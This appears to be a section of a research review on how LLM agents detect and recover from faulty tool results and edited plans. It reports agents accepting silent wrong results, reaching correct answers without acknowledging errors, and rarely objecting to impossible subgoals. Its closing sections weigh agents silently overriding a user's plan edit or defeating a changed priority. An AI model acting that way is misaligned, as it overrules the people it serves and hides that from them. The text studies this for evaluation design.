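The agents' main difficulty with temporary faults was noticing them, since a retry fixes both kinds. The warning made a large difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks when there were no faults, but only about 6 percent when a tool returned a silent wrong result and the prompt contained no warning. With the warning, it completed 28 percent when the fault was temporary and 25 percent when it was lasting. So it could detect some of these errors but did not usually look for them. Both prompts told the agent to take every fact from a tool and never to substitute its own knowledge, which may have made it more likely to accept a wrong result.

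Recovery was best when the graph had a simple substitute for the broken tool, and it fell as the graphs became more complex. The number of calls and faults may also have contributed to the drop, because the most complex tasks averaged 11 calls, about twice as many as the simplest, and could contain a separate fault in each branch.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues never gave the agents a plan. The graph belonged to the evaluators, so a successful detour shows that an agent can find another path, but not that it can give up a faulty plan. Plan-editing experiments could still borrow the list of valid paths, because it settles in advance which departures would complete the task. They could also borrow the measure of wasted effort. If a successful repair takes $c$ calls and the shortest possible one takes $c^*$, its cost is

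$$1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)},$$

and a failed repair costs 1. After the £95 booking, the travel agent needs at least three calls, to cancel, rebook and write to the hotel. If it takes five, the cost is 0.4.

### The next call after a broken tool

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the first step of a recovery. In 300 recorded runs, they replaced the result of an important tool with an error, added a substitute tool to the list, and asked 12 models for the next action. The models switched to the substitute in 37.7 percent (InternVL3.5-30B) to 78.0 percent (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases. GPT-4o switched in 42.3 percent and used some other tool in 46.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3 percent. Hardly any model refused to continue.

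The best response depends on the fault, although Sun and colleagues treat switching as the best. In ToolMaze, a retry is the right response to a temporary error. Some of GPT-4o's other calls may also have been sensible first steps in a longer repair, such as checking which data were still available. Like any test on frozen histories, this one shows only how the models began to respond.

### Recovery without an explanation

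*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, took successful ReAct runs on HotpotQA, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue to completion with tools that returned unaltered results. The study included 3,175 altered runs across three models and six kinds of alteration.

The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5 percent of the judged runs. In 54.8 percent of all judged runs, it did so without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed errors in fluent text. Recovery depended most on the model, with rates of 94 to 98 percent for gpt-4.1 and 71 to 78 percent for Llama-3.3-70B.

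An agent can answer correctly after its evidence has been altered without having detected the error. Otani and colleagues note that modern models can answer many HotpotQA questions without tools. An agent that already knew the answer could ignore the altered page, and one that happened to search again could find the truth without realising that anything had been wrong. If the altered item were a plan step, the scheme above would give both of these cases the same code as actual detection, the second one. Counting only explicit objections as recoveries would miss many of them, but counting every correct answer would include cases of luck and prior knowledge.

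Asking for an answer before and after the tool result helps to separate these cases. *ToolGate* (2026) did this with agents that answer questions about images. When the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool result was wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9 percent. The other 266 answers stayed right, but they don't count as recoveries because the agent had the right answer before the call. For a plan edit, the experimenter can ask the agent on a frozen history which flight it would book, once before the edit and once after it. The experimenter should discard these answers to keep them out of the live run.

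### Getting back to an earlier state

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) defined recovery more narrowly, as restoring an earlier state of the computer. They studied agents that operate desktop software with a mouse and keyboard. From successful runs, they kept those whose recorded actions worked again on every replay. They stopped each run partway, drove the agent off course with wrong actions, and gave it up to ten steps to return. For a recovery to count, the screen had to match and the task had to succeed when they replayed the rest of the original actions.

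Replaying the remaining actions can reveal hidden damage. After the travel agent cancels its £95 booking, for example, the booking page may look as it did before even though a second reservation is still open. The experimenter should check the environment as well as the agent's messages, because a repair that looks complete in the record may be incomplete.

Agents seldom restored the earlier state when they continued from the wrong one without being told to go back. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, restored it less than 1 percent of the time on average. Telling agents to return and showing them the target screen raised success by an average of 17.86 points. Bang and colleagues conclude that the ability to recover was mostly latent.

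The low rate without instructions is weaker evidence about recovery in the ordinary sense, because an agent whose job is to finish a task has no reason to restore an old screen if it can correct the mistake and move on. For example, an agent that has typed the wrong name into a form can replace the name and submit the form. This completes the task but fails this test, because the original remaining actions no longer fit. For a plan edit, undoing the step and compensating for it both count as "follows, then repairs".

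Adding a recovery procedure to full runs made little difference to success rates. Over two runs each, success rose from 70.3 to 71.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8 to 41.6 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9 to 51.6 percent for EvoCUA-32B. These changes are at most slightly larger than the reported variation between runs. In one failure, the agent was supposed to select some text and then align it, but the imperfectly restored screen had the pointer over the alignment button, so the agent clicked the button without selecting the text.

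### Why a bad observation is different from a bad plan

*Tools Fail* (2024) divides the handling of a silent tool error into detecting it, finding its source and planning a recovery. All three tasks change when the error is in the plan. If a tool returns a negative stock count, the agent can see that the number is impossible, call the tool again or consult another source. But if the user ruled out late flights and the plan says only "Book the cheapest flight", the agent can't detect the error by rereading the step. It has to compare the step with the request, and even then it may blame the airline's search for offering a late flight.

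An altered observation also leaves the agent's instructions intact. In the HotpotQA study, the question was still correct and every later tool call returned unaltered results, so the agent could recover by continuing its task as usual. An edited plan, however, stays in the context and directs later steps, so the agent may carry out each step well and still be working toward the wrong result.

The effect of an edit may also depend on what the model already believes. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that tool results can help a model when its belief is weak but can also overwrite a strong, correct belief. The harm is concentrated where the model already had better support for its answer than the tool was likely to provide. A model may have a firm belief about who directed a film, but it has no comparable belief about whether this user wants the cheapest flight or the earliest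 one. Its resistance to a wrong fact is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to a changed priority.

Plans also differ from observations in authority, because an agent is usually supposed to follow a plan but is supposed to test evidence. An agent working as intended could therefore recover often from bad observations and rarely from bad plans. These studies are best used to find out whether an agent can notice problems, retry and change tools, but they cannot be used to determine how often it will reject a faulty plan.

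Sun and colleagues come closer because they also changed plans. Three models each drafted a plan for each of 400 executable tasks, then revised it after a stronger model criticised the draft. The same executor ran both versions. On the 200 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, the share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, but the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. For example, GPT-4o's plans went from 35.0 to 65.5 percent correct, while its average reward went from 0.56 to 0.63.

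Agents may often get past a defective plan, either by repairing it or by paying it little attention. Or they may often fail for reasons that a better plan does not fix. The averages are consistent with both explanations, and coding the runs with the five outcomes would help tell them apart. The revisions may also have added new information, as in *PAUSE*, and the plans were revised before the first call rather than during the run.

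### Agents that can hand a step back

An executor needs a way to object to a faulty step before the step is carried out. In the ordinary planner-executor agent that *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* uses for comparison, the executor returns an action together with a status, such as "impossible" or "stuck", and the software carries out the action before consulting the planner. That may be harmless for a move in a puzzle, but a £95 booking would already have been made by the time the planner received the objection. The paper's own method, ConPAct, adds a "discuss" status that comes without an action, so the environment stays as it is while the planner and executor exchange messages.

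An agent that can hand back a subgoal it is unable to carry out may still rarely do so. In one experiment, GPT-5.6-sol received subgoals that were impossible in its current situation in a box-pushing puzzle or a small grid world, and it handed them back in 0.4 percent of cases. When another model, Opus-5, supplied the relevant facts about the situation, the rate rose to 94.5 percent. With irrelevant text of the same length the rate stayed at 0.4 percent, and with random statements in the same format it was 0.1 percent. The subgoal and the observation were the same in every condition.

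An agent that carries out a faulty edited step without objecting may seem deferential when it has not noticed the problem. The experimenter can test for this by running another branch that states the conflict outright, for example "the £95 flight lands at 19:25, and the user's limit is 18:00". If the agent now objects, it was willing to depart from the plan but had not compared the arrival time with the limit. If it still books the flight, there is another explanation, perhaps how much authority it gives the plan.

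In ConPAct, the planner and the executor each report key facts about the current state, such as the number of boxes on their targets, in a fixed format. A program compares the reports, and if they conflict, both roles reconsider their reading of the state and, if necessary, the subgoal or the action. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the weaker GPT-5.6-terra as executor, this raised the success rate in the grid world from 38.6 to 54.4 percent. In the box puzzle, the same pair resolved 98.0 percent of its disagreements when both roles reconsidered, compared with 37.7 percent when only the executor did.

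The researchers also trained smaller models on such exchanges. In one version, a teacher model rewrites recorded runs as conversations between planner and executor, inserting hypothetical misreadings or faulty subgoals followed by feedback and a correction. The student learns from the corrected replies and sees the errors only as context. In the grid world, Qwen3-VL-32B reached 33.9 percent with this method and 39.7 percent when trained on conversations the teacher had produced live. It reached 15.8 percent after ordinary training on plans and actions. The training covers faulty subgoals, but it aims more broadly to get the planner and executor to agree on the facts.

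Models can agree and still be wrong. After discussion, the trained models' reports in the box puzzle were consistent and correct in 77.7 to 93.5 percent of cases, depending on the models. Because the method compares readings of the state, it also would not catch the missing deadline by itself. The planner and executor could agree that the flight lands at 19:25 and still book it.

An agent like this is another kind of replanner in a plan-editing experiment. If an edit contradicts what both roles can see, they may discuss the edit and drop it before the executor acts. The discussion would at least be in the record, so the coder could mark the branch as an open revision.

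### When departing from the plan is right

Whether the travel agent should restore the deadline depends on why it disappeared. If a copying error removed it from the plan, the agent is right to book the £140 flight, because the 6 p.m. deadline is still in the user's request. But the agent could make the same calls if the user had deleted the deadline on purpose after the hotel offered a late check-in. The request at the top of the context would then be out of date, and restoring the deadline from it would override the user's latest decision and cost them £45 more.

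A benchmark that defines success by the original request would count booking the £140 flight as a success whether the user removed the deadline or the plan was saved incorrectly. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance what the edit represents and give the agent a way to know. For example, the experimenter can run the same edit twice, telling the agent the first time that the user removed the deadline and the second time that part of the plan may not have been saved correctly. A competent agent should follow the edit in the first case and check the original request in the second. Both cases need testing, because an agent that always books the £95 flight would look obedient in the first, and one that always books the £140 flight would look robust in the second.

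An agent has less reason to depart from an edited plan when it disagrees with the user's priority than when the edit conflicts with the facts or the user's request. If the user changes "cheapest" to "earliest", the agent may reasonably point out the extra cost, but booking the cheaper £140 flight anyway would defeat the instruction, even if most travellers would have preferred that flight. The agent can refuse an impossible step, such as booking a 7 a.m. flight that the search never returned, without defeating the instruction.

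Agents recognise some kinds of impossible task more reliably than others. In Sun and colleagues' tests of impossible tasks, models refused 60 to 80 percent of those with contradictory requirements. When the researchers had removed a necessary tool, models refused 2 to 75 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 16 percent. Agents may therefore object more often to an edit that openly contradicts the request than to one that relies on a missing tool, even though the second makes success impossible.

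How the agent departs from an edited plan also matters. An agent that doubts an edited step can ask the user before making a booking that is hard to reverse. If it is only choosing which page to read first, asking would be a nuisance, and a short note about the change would be enough. If the agent departs silently and happens to be right, it completes the task, but the user can't tell that the agent overruled them and may rely on their next edit for something more important.
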